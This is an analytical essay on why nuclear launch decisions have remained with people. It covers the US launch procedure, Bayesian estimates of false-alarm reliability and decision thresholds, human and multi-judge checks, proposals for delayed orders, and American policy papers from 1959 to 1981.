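# Unreliable Warning or Settled Principle: Why Nuclear Launch Decisions Stayed with People

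## How a launch is decided, and two explanations for keeping people in charge

As far as the public record shows, none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons lets a machine decide, in normal operation, whether to use them. In the United States the president decides, and in nearly all the others a single head of state appears to. This needs explaining because leaders have so little time to respond to an attack. A missile from Russia reaches the United States in about thirty minutes. Military planners have worked since the late 1950s on ways to respond faster, and they automated a good deal but left the decision to people.

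People usually give one of two explanations for why humans still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The *reliability explanation* is that sensors and computers made too many mistakes. The *principle explanation* is that governments believe a person with authority must decide, however good the machines are. While machines were poor, both explanations supported leaving the decision to humans, so it was easy not to ask which was the actual reason. The answer will matter in practice if AI makes the assessment of an attack far more reliable.

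### From launch to order

The American procedure is the best documented. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle pieced it together from official documents and interviews with people who once worked in the system.

Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Their data go through ground stations to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the American nuclear forces; and to the Pentagon's command center. Warning teams then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Software does much of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the results. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that detecting a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which takes some knowledge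 of politics.

Next, five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, look for the missiles in mid-flight. They could find an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The system uses both satellites and radars because they work on different physical principles and so are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, describes two more checks against a *false alarm*, meaning a report of an attack when there is none. Analysts weigh the warning against the international situation, and a conference compares independent sources before it reaches an assessment. However, a president is not required to wait for the radars.

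More senior people join the conference until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Advisers describe the attack and go through the options, which are in a book of war plans that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. The president can choose a plan, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait for the missiles to land. To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The card proves that the caller is the president, but it does not unlock any weapon.

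The Pentagon's command center then encrypts the order into a message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews check the message's codes against codes in their own safes. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Only two crews need to turn their keys, so three crews, or six of the ten officers, could refuse without preventing the launch. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, submarine missiles take twelve to fifteen minutes, and neither can be recalled after launch.

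Many people take part in this sequence, but very few of them decide anything. The officers in the bunkers check that the order is genuine, but they have almost no way of knowing whether it is wise, or even why it was given. In this debate, *human in the loop* means that no weapon is launched until a person has decided that it should be, so having an officer turn a key is not enough by itself.

The president would have little time to decide. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, puts the flight from Russian territory at around thirty minutes and says that missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half that time. Of the thirty minutes, roughly ten go to the radars. Another seven go to the launch itself, because the research organization RAND estimated in a 1975 report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), that US land-based missiles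 would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That leaves about thirteen minutes to assess the warning, find the president, explain the situation and get an answer. Some analysts conclude that the president would have less than ten of those minutes. Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, subtracts more time for establishing that the attack is real and arrives at two or three minutes at best. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the same seven minutes would have to come out of about fifteen.

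### Firing before, during or after the attack

A government has to rush this decision only if it wants to *launch on warning*, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. The alternative is *riding out an attack*, which means absorbing the first strike and then deciding how to respond with whatever forces survive.

The term *launch under attack* is confusing because American and Soviet usage differ. In American usage since the late 1970s, it means nearly the same as launch on warning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically. In Soviet usage, it meant firing during an attack, after the first detonations. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a research blog, takes the Soviet definition from handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. According to Khromov, Soviet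 leaders would have used the warning time to prepare, and could have given the order to launch only once nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. It is unclear whether Russia still works this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) wrote that Russia would wait for its ground radars before deciding to launch, but might still decide before impact.

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning but says it does not depend on it. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand a first attack and that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. In practice, the pressure to launch on warning comes mostly from missiles in silos, which can escape an attack only by being fired. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and come back.

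### Three questions that run together

Arguments about nuclear launch tend to mix up three questions: what evidence of an attack is good enough, when a country should fire, and who decides. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) similarly separates the question of who should hold the authority from questions about procedure, delegation, and military versus civilian control.

The answers can be combined in different ways. The American option accepts evidence from sensors, allows firing before impact, and has the president decide. *Automatic retaliation* is a system that would order a nuclear strike once set conditions were met, with no further human decision. Its designers could require the best evidence, actual nuclear explosions, and have it fire late, but it would still take the last decision away from people. A government could also reject launch on warning outright but care little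 whether a person or a machine gave the order afterwards.

A person can object to launch on warning without objecting to machines giving the order. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued against a quick-launch option because American warning systems were "just not good enough". Better satellites would meet that objection. Another critique from the same administration conceded that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but held that no president should have to. That objection is to haste, so better satellites would not meet it. Neither critic was addressing whether a computer may give the order, though it is easy to misread their documents as answering that question.

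### How strong a claim?

Each explanation has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form of the reliability explanation is that the mistakes of sensors and computers would have been enough to keep people in charge, even if governments had no scruples about letting machines decide. The weak form is only that the mistakes contributed. The strong form of the principle explanation is that governments would have kept people in charge even if the machines had been flawless. The weak form is that a belief about who may decide was one of their reasons.

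Both explanations can be true in their strong forms, because either reason alone could be enough to keep people in charge. The fact that no government handed over the decision therefore tells us little, since we would see the same result whether one reason applied or both did. The useful cases are those in which one reason did not apply, for example because the sensors had improved or the evidence of an attack was beyond dispute.

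The principle explanation also needs taking apart, because people mean at least three things by it.

One version of the principle is *political command over the military*, and the historical evidence for it is excellent. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that no further atomic bomb was to fall on Japan without the president's express authority. Three years later President Truman told the defense secretary that the decision would stay in presidential hands, and not go to "some dashing lieutenant colonel". This became formal policy in September 1948. But Truman feared an officer with too much initiative, which a computer doesn't have. A machine that carried out the president's instructions exactly might serve political command better than a long chain of officers, so this evidence supports the principle explanation less than it first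 seems to.

Political command has not been constant either. Governments want their weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders it and never to work otherwise, and these aims conflict. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma, and War on the Rocks, a defense journal, describes nuclear states shifting between the two priorities. Narang (2020) calls a system "assertive" if its weapons stay safe unless the center acts. The opposite is a "delegative" system, in which commanders can fire on their own. American presidents at times used *predelegation*, permission given in advance for commanders to order nuclear use in stated circumstances. That looks more like a trade-off than a fixed principle, although predelegation still left the decision to people.

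Another version concerns legal authority. *Launch authority* is the recognized right to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats the president's authority as inherent in the constitutional role of commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle traces it largely to policy tradition. President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that he saw no logic in it and that "History had given him this power." Either way, American service members must obey an order only if it is lawful and comes from someone entitled to give it, and on this explanation a computer program is not entitled because it holds no office. But the law may still not require a person at the final moment. If a president may authorize commanders in advance, a lawyer could argue that a president may also authorize a machine. I would not be surprised if governments under pressure read their own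 law either way.

The version of the principle explanation closest to what most people have in mind is *moral responsibility*, the view that a person must make, and answer for, a choice to kill on this scale. Truman reportedly told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. A Brookings essay describes "thoughtfulness and compassion" in the way people handled three Cold War crises, and expresses doubt that machines of the time would have shown the same. But if compassion matters because compassionate people make better decisions, the argument is about performance, and a good enough machine would remove the reason to prefer a person. The argument belongs to the principle explanation only if a person should decide even when a machine would decide better.

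### Two causes that can pass for principle

Leaders may want to keep the power for themselves. Knight-Boyle thinks Truman took control in August 1945 partly because others had planned the first bombings with so little presidential involvement. Truman later refused to give the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, a written promise of consultation, and in a 1951 paper the State Department insisted that the president's authority be "in no way limited by commitments to others". Eisenhower accepted formal consultation procedures with Britain, but with wording that preserved the president's freedom to act. These examples concern allies rather than computers, but a leader who will not share the decision with a close ally is unlikely to hand it to a computer, and will probably describe the refusal in terms of duty. One way to tell whether the motive is duty or power is to ask how leaders react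 to a second person with a veto, which someone who cares about human judgment might welcome but someone guarding their power would not.

The other explanation, which I suspect most discussions underrate, is that governments may not have needed the speed. Chambers and colleagues observe that the more of a country's forces would survive an attack, the less urgent any decision becomes. Speed is a large part of a machine's advantage, and it is of little use to a government with submarines hidden at sea. People would then stay in charge because nobody had a reason to replace them. If so, automation should appeal to governments whose forces or leaders are vulnerable, and its few advocates do argue from this vulnerability. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out their case that an enemy's first strike might cripple the command system before anyone could retaliate, and that an automated system would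 make retaliation more certain. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need such a system, based on AI, to maintain deterrence.

### What the evidence can reveal about motive

Motives are hard to establish even for one person, and harder for governments that keep secrets. Hill and Gerras (2024) write that American leaders promised a human in the loop during the Cold War to calm public fears, and a promise made for that purpose may or may not have been sincere. Some official statements were deliberately vague. A Reagan directive on nuclear planning called for leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. Private papers are better evidence, but an official who objects to something on principle may well argue from false alarms instead, because colleagues would find a false alarm much harder to dismiss.

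The systems that governments built are harder to fake than policy statements, and they exposed a gap between official policy and actual planning. General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces as the Cold War ended, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. In remarks quoted by Blair (2014), he said the planners never accepted this and built a process that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. The systems are less helpful in explaining why a person remained at the center. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists automation in early warning, in the retargeting of missiles and in rockets that transmit launch codes, so governments plainly had no general objection to using machines in the launch process. The person who remains may also add less than a diagram of the process suggests, because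 leaders already decide on information that computers have processed, as *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2023) points out.

Experiments, unlike history, can make the machine more accurate and change nothing else. However, the participants are rarely heads of state and have nothing at stake. Experiments can still challenge the assumption that people reject nuclear weapons on principle. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their views depended largely on military usefulness rather than a taboo. Presidents may be different, but expressing horror at nuclear weapons doesn't prove that they object on principle either.

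The table shows what one would expect to find in the past if each cause had worked alone.

| Question about the past | Reliability explanation | Principle explanation | Leaders guarding their power | Forces that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do objections to automatic launch fade as sensors improve? | Yes | No | No | No; they fade if forces become vulnerable |
| Do people keep the decision when the evidence is unambiguous, as after nuclear explosions? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, while the leader can still act | Yes, while waiting costs little |
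| Do leaders let commanders fire without them? | No clear prediction | Not under political command; possibly under legal authority or moral responsibility | Rarely | Rarely, since there is little need |
| When does automatic retaliation become tempting? | When the machines earn trust | Never, if a person must make the final decision | When it protects the leader's own control | When a first strike could destroy the forces or the leadership |

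## How reliable a warning must be to justify a launch

The reliability explanation rests on the claim that warning systems raised false alarms too often for anyone to launch weapons based on their reports. Probability theory can show what rate of false alarms is too high. The answer depends partly on the sensors, but just as much on how likely an attack was before the alarm and on what a country loses by waiting.

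### How likely an alarm is to be real

An alarm can come about in two ways. Either an attack is under way and the sensors have caught it, or there is no attack and something has gone wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(attack, given an alarm) = d × a / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

Here a is the chance, before any alarm, of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the sensors catch an attack if one happens, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

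Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on a given day, the sensors catch 99% of attacks, and there is one serious false alarm a year, so f is 1/365. Then only about one alarm in 2,800 is real. The sensors rarely miss an attack, but attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Over a million days, or more than 2,700 years, there would be about one attack and more than 2,700 false alarms.

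| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm a year | One false alarm in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: one in a million | Real about once in 2,800 alarms | Real about 27% of the time |
| Crisis day: one in a thousand | Real about 27% of the time | Real about 99.7% of the time |

Making a sensor a thousand times more reliable raises the odds that an alarm is real by as much as a thousandfold increase in the odds of an attack that day. An alarm from the same sensor can therefore deserve almost no belief in a quiet week and a good deal in a crisis, and engineers control only the sensor's reliability. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same "base-rate trap" in mass surveillance, where real targets are so rare that a flag is weak evidence that the person flagged is one.

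Nobody knows the background chance of a nuclear attack. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, used the record of wars since 1816 to estimate that NATO has about an 8.8% chance of being attacked in a given year. That is roughly one in 4,000 a day, more than 200 times the figure in the example. But the estimate covers wars of every size, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a surprise nuclear strike. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that with so little evidence the figures "may be fuzzy", which seems to understate the uncertainty.

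The background chance of an attack also depends on how the defender behaves. If officers dismiss every alarm on a quiet day, that becomes the best time to attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticizes a "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike" among Americans who assume war would build up slowly.

NORAD's procedure took the background into account, though crudely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report. In a crisis, intelligence was already positive, so a single faulty sensor could trigger such a report. Under the illustrative numbers for an ordinary sensor on a crisis day, nearly three-quarters of these "high-confidence" reports would be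 wrong.

In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. There was some reason for this. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) shows that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor was informative, but American analysts misread it. Sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, however, and losing one is evidence of attack only to the extent that an attack makes such a loss more likely.

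### When firing early is worth the risk

Even a 99.7% chance that an attack is real may not justify firing before impact. Let p be that chance. Let C be the cost of a mistaken war, and let B be the gain from firing early, rather than waiting, when the attack is real. Firing early is better on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which means that p must exceed the threshold

p* = C / (B + C)

B includes only the value gained by retaliating now instead of after the warheads land. That value comes from using missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos and from being sure that somebody is still alive to give the order. C includes the destruction of one's own country, because the other side would retaliate against an unprovoked strike.

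Medicine has used the same kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived one threshold for when to test a patient and another for when to treat without further testing. Between the two, a doctor should get more information, which a president with ten minutes to decide has very little time to do.

We can use Bayes' rule and the threshold to calculate how rare false alarms would have to be. The following figures are again illustrative and assume sensors that catch 99% of attacks.

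| Cost of a mistaken war, compared with the gain from firing early | Threshold p* | False alarms allowed, ordinary day | False alarms allowed, crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 91% | One in 28,000 years | One in 28 years |
| 100 times | 99% | One in 280,000 years | One in 280 years |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | One in 2.8 million years | One in 2,800 years |

Warning systems have existed for only decades, so no one could know that a system met most of these standards. As B shrinks toward zero, p* approaches 1, and no possible sensor would be reliable enough to justify firing. If waiting has advantages of its own, such as a better choice of targets, B may even be negative, and a president should then wait even when certain that the attack is real.

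Much of the argument about launch on warning is therefore about B. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a country can deal with false alarms better if its forces can survive an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) that rapid launch has practically no security benefit. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American missiles survived in their silos. It also cites an analysis in which the United States had more warheads per remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty.

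Missiles are only part of B, though. A strike could also kill the president, and Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, warns that getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, from launching on impact to launching on warning, by the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond at all. Considering only the probability of an accidental strike would always favor waiting.

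A defender of launch on warning could object that the formula leaves out deterrence, since an enemy who expects a quick response may never attack. This has some force, but the likelihood of retaliation should deter an attacker, rather than its speed. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) presents a model of alliances in which an attacker holds back once retaliation is probable enough, given what the attacker could gain and lose. Firing early helps only if waiting would make retaliation less likely, which again depends on what survives.

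### Two sensors and the faults they share

Adding a second sensor can make a warning much more reliable than a modest improvement to the first sensor would. If the two sensors err independently, the strength of their evidence multiplies, and a double false alarm becomes very rare. Officials in the 1970s claimed that two kinds of sensor would almost never fail together. Marsh (1985) later quantified this claim in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

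Marsh took six false alarms in six years as a rate of one a year. If a president would fire on a warning from one kind of sensor, a dangerous alarm could come about once a year. If the president required warnings from both satellites and radar, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed to carry out a launch. For a thirty-minute missile flight, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27 in 525,600, which gave Marsh an expected wait of about 19,467 years. Marsh thought the actual wait would be even longer, because the calculation used one combined rate for satellites and radars and so also counted pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor.

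The calculation assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that affects both sensors, a double false alarm happens about once a century instead of once in 19,467 years. On a day when the chance of an attack is one in a million, and with each sensor catching 99% of attacks, a double alarm is real about 87% of the time if the errors are independent. That figure falls to about 25% if one false alarm in a thousand has a shared cause, and to about 3% if one in a hundred does.

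Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, but their data may pass through the same computers. Both may also correctly detect a harmless rocket, in which case their agreement shows only that a rocket is there. Falcone and colleagues add that an attacker could feed false data into several systems at once. They also worry about machine learning, because missile attacks are so rare that developers must train the software on simulations. If the intelligence behind the simulations is wrong, every program trained on them could make the same mistake. Adding more sensors that share such weaknesses would mostly increase confidence in a warning without making it more reliable.

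### A person as an independent check

A person can serve as one more sensor. *Out of the Loop Again* uses the standard example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who attributed a warning to computer error and did not pass it on. The value of such a check depends on how well the person distinguishes real attacks from false alarms. Suppose an officer would confirm 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. The officer's confirmation would then multiply the odds of a real attack by nine, raising a 27% probability to about 77%.

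Adding more judges can make the decision more reliable still. In Aambø's model, a coalition of four countries votes on whether to retaliate, and giving one country the whole decision performed worst across the cases tested. With the same illustrative percentages in Aambø's formula, a single judge would retaliate against 90% of real attacks and 10% of false ones. Requiring three of four judges to agree would raise the first figure to about 95% and cut the second to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the judges decide independently, which Aambø concedes is "highly unlikely in a real scenario", since allies share intelligence and talk to one another. Officers and advisers looking at the same screen are hardly more independent.

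The human check becomes worthless if the person simply repeats what the machine reports. Falcone and colleagues explain how a warning system could encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Because attacks almost never happen, the software correctly reports "no attack" day after day, and operators come to think it more accurate than it is. If new software also hides the raw data, an operator with less than two minutes has only the software's report to rely on, and would exercise very little judgment.

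A better machine also reduces what an honest, attentive person can add. If the alarm is real 99.7% of the time, then out of 1,000 alarms the officer in the example would stop two or three mistaken launches and about a hundred responses to real attacks. If a mistaken war is less than about 40 times as bad as losing the gain from firing early, the government should ignore the officer's refusal. If it is more than about 3,250 times as bad, the government shouldn't fire even when the officer agrees. The officer's opinion should affect the decision only between those two ratios. The range is wide, but its lower end rises as the machine improves, unless the officer improves too.

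Marsh recognized in 1985 that involving more people in the process meant no launch would be automatic, but it also took time and added the risk of human error.

### Ordering a response that can still be stopped

Much of the difficulty is that the president must choose before anyone knows whether the attack is real. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, wants to relax that constraint. A president might be too uncertain to answer a real attack, or might answer a false one with missiles that nobody can recall. Winnefeld thinks both mistakes become more likely when the president believes the only options are to launch immediately or do nothing.

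The proposal, which Winnefeld calls "decide under attack", adds a delayed order for submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to strike a few hours later. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order before the strike began. If warheads did arrive and killed the president, the forces would carry it out. A president who survived could change the plan in response to what had happened. A president who was certain from the start could still launch at once.

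This changes both sides of the threshold calculation. Firing immediately gains less, because retaliation no longer depends on the president surviving the attack. A mistaken delayed order is also far less dangerous than a mistaken launch, because it leads to war only if nobody can cancel it. Suppose that a mistaken war is 1,000 times as bad as failing to have the order in place during a real attack, and that one cancellation in 10,000 fails. The threshold for giving the order then drops from 99.9% to about 9%, so a president could reasonably give it even if the alarm was probably false.

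Winnefeld considers the remaining risk tiny because it would take a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. This again assumes that the failures are independent. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal and extend it to cyberattacks, describe how an adversary could defeat it by faking a warning across several systems, waiting for the order, and then cutting the communications needed to cancel it. They answer that a few hours is a long time, and that other means of communication would still work because no warheads had landed. This is a fair answer, but it makes the scheme's safety depend on the links that carry the cancellation.

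Bombers already offer something similar, because their crews can turn back, but Winnefeld notes that they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert. Winnefeld also insists that the decision would not be automatic, and a president would indeed have made it. But once the order is out, the strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it. A president who died in the first hour would have made the final decision while still unsure whether there was an attack.

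### Estimates of war by mistake

Several researchers have tried to calculate the overall danger. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the warning and launch sequence in a superpower crisis. They concluded that short missile flights would leave almost no time to identify a false alarm unless both sides adopted launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that under that policy a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

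The figure is alarming, but it depends on what counts as a false alarm and how people respond to one. Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference that NORAD called to evaluate a possible threat, between 43 and 255 a year. Marsh counted only alarms that reached the next level, which never happened more than twice in a year. The earlier model also treated retaliation as automatic once time ran out, which left out the person who would decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues describe the 1986 estimate more cautiously, as the chance of an unresolved alarm that might put a leader under great pressure to launch.

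Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. They ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. They took one American-Russian crisis every fifty years as the most likely rate, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. For false alarms they used American figures from 1977 to 1983 and assumed Russian systems behaved similarly. In calm periods, a warning reached the leaders only if two kinds of sensor indicated an attack. In a crisis, one alert that nobody had resolved in time could be enough.

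The average estimate was a 2% chance per year that either country would launch because of a false warning, with a median of 0.9%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1%. Crises therefore accounted for about half of the danger, although on these assumptions they take up less than 0.2% of the time. This makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, which fits the earlier lesson about background risk.

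The weakest input is the chance that a leader who receives a serious false warning will launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, and that leader did not launch. They estimated such probabilities by first treating every value as equally likely and then updating on the recorded cases. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader will launch. That estimate deserves little weight because it rests on almost no data and leaves out most of what is known about how leaders decide.

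The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, even with the same sensors, because officers would have longer to discover that a warning was false. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would cut the risk roughly in half.

### Who applies the threshold

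The formulas contain no term for who decides. A president or a computer can compare a probability with a threshold, and neither should launch when the probability is too low. Unreliable warning is therefore a reason to wait, but not by itself a reason to have a president decide instead of a computer.

Unreliable sensors explain human control of launch decisions only if people reject false alarms that machines would accept, without rejecting too many real ones. That may well have been true of Cold War machines. But this is a claim about performance, and a second machine with separate data and separate faults could in theory provide the same check.

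Someone who favors the principle explanation might assign a higher C to a mistaken war started by a machine, on the grounds that such a war is worse. That would raise the threshold, but a good enough machine could still meet it. A principle that a person must decide, however good the machine, therefore needs some justification other than this calculation.

The arithmetic is also a much weaker argument against a machine that launches only after nuclear weapons have exploded across the country's own territory. Those explosions are far stronger evidence of an attack than any satellite report, and a government that waits for them has given up the advantage of firing early. If that government still requires a person to give the order, the unreliability of missile warning is a poor explanation for the requirement.

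## What American policy papers say, 1959 to 1981

In 1959 the United States could not detect a missile attack before it landed. By the mid-1970s its satellites could report a launch within about two minutes. If officials opposed launch on warning because the sensors were poor, their objections should have weakened as the sensors improved. Many of these officials' papers are now public, largely through the National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes formerly secret documents. The Archive's editors sometimes suggest a motive that an official never stated. Their guesses are often reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than the official's own words.

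Officials had four main objections to launching on warning: the sensors might be wrong, the president would have to decide too fast, the president might lose control of the decision, and being ready to launch this way might make a crisis less stable because each side would feel more pressure to act first. Better sensors directly address the risk of error but do much less about haste, control or stability.

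### Missiles that nobody could recall

The idea of firing on warning came before the sensors it needed. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's science committee, told President Eisenhower that infrared detectors could spot Soviet missiles as they took off, so American missiles could "be fired before they are destroyed". Wiesner and the other science advisers doubted that the Air Force's proposed infrared satellite, MIDAS, would work, and preferred to put the detectors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

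A year later, the National Security Council's Planning Board was much less keen. In *U. S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960), the board called it "questionable" whether American doctrine would permit launching missiles "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system", because missiles are "irrecallable". The Air Force could, by contrast, send up its bombers even on a doubtful warning, because the crews would turn back unless they received a second order.

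The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of northern radars, would soon provide about 15 minutes of warning. The Board doubted that this "or any other warning system" could inspire enough confidence to launch missiles before bombs had exploded. It also doubted that 15 to 25 minutes was long enough to inform officials, judge the evidence and send an order. It wanted a reliable "bomb alarm", a network of detectors near the bases that would report actual nuclear explosions.

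When the Board wrote of "any other warning system", it was predicting how much confidence such a system could give, so a good enough system would have met its objection. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, the Archive's first collection on the subject, reads the paper as tacit support for launching only after confirmed explosions. That is a fair inference, although the Board never stated it as a rule.

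Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, had raised a different objection a few weeks before the Board's paper. NATO's commander wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after a warning. Smith asked why a force designed to survive an attack would need an "instant reaction". The argument the Archive's editors report is about survival, though they suggest that inaccurate warning may also have worried him.

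The position of Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, is harder to classify. In November 1961 he assured Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, bring the president into a conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Burr doubts this, because the Atlas missiles of the time were cumbersome and slow to prepare. But McNamara reportedly did not intend to use such a capability. General Bernard Schriever once defended MIDAS by saying it would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness, McNamara was "furious" and answered that as long as he and Kennedy were in office "the United States would never launch on warning", even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead.

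This account is second-hand, from a historian's later interview with the witness, Jack Ruina. If it is accurate, McNamara went further than the Planning Board, because Schriever was offering a better sensor and McNamara still refused. The remark gives no reason, but the 10,000 missiles suggest one. With enough missiles, some would survive any attack, and nobody would need to fire early. When McNamara rejected the Air Force's plans to deploy MIDAS in August 1962, the stated reasons were that it cost too much, it duplicated other systems, and stronger silos had made early warning less important. So the most absolute refusal on record may have had more to do with having forces that would survive an attack than with sensors or principle.

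McNamara's department soon stopped treating the subject as off limits. By 1967 Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's senior analysts, was listing "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that gave Soviet leaders "a great deal to worry about".

### Satellites arrive as the silos become vulnerable

The MIDAS program continued under other names. In 1966 the Air Force launched three test satellites. According to the National Security Archive's history of the satellites, the first failed because of its booster, but at least one of the other two detected a type of Soviet submarine missile with an extraordinarily dim heat signature. The government then decided to build a working constellation, later called the Defense Support Program, which became operational in the early 1970s.

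In 1968 Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was studying a threat called "pindown". Soviet submarines would explode warheads high above the American silos, so that the missiles inside could not safely fly out before heavier Soviet missiles arrived to destroy them. Its planners called firing on warning "the best military answer to the pindown threat", but "politically unacceptable". They thought the political objections might diminish, and that new warning systems and more "streamlined national command authority procedures" might make the idea more widely acceptable.

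This prediction, made by people inside the system, is close to what the reliability explanation would suggest. But the planners predicted that politicians would accept firing early, and the procedures the planners hoped to streamline still ended with an order from a national leader. The Archive's editors think firing on warning was unacceptable "probably because it reduced presidential control". The planners may have had the same reason in mind, or they may have been thinking of Congress and the public.

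In 1969 the Nixon White House had a political reason to argue against launch on warning, because opponents of missile defense, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., had suggested it as another way to save the land-based missiles. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, prepared a paper for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to use with newspaper columnists. The paper called launch on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors gave many false reports. Half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. But Lynn also reported that the new satellite "may produce one false alarm per year".

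Because Lynn was supplying arguments for a public debate, the paper is poor evidence of what the White House feared most. Its numbers are more useful. Someone who objected to launch on warning only because of the radar's record would have had to soften that objection once the satellites came into use. But one false alarm a year is still far too many to rely on a satellite alone, since outside a crisis almost every alarm would be false.

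Gerard Smith returned to the subject in 1970 as head of the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The chief Soviet negotiator had remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles before an enemy's missiles landed. Smith asked whether governments should plan to fire on "the possibly fallible reading of signals", and said doing so would be "very dangerous" and raise the risk of unwanted war. He accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans might have "some deterrent value", but thought it would be riskier for the Soviets to misunderstand them. To reassure the Soviet side, he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt a strategy of launching on warning.

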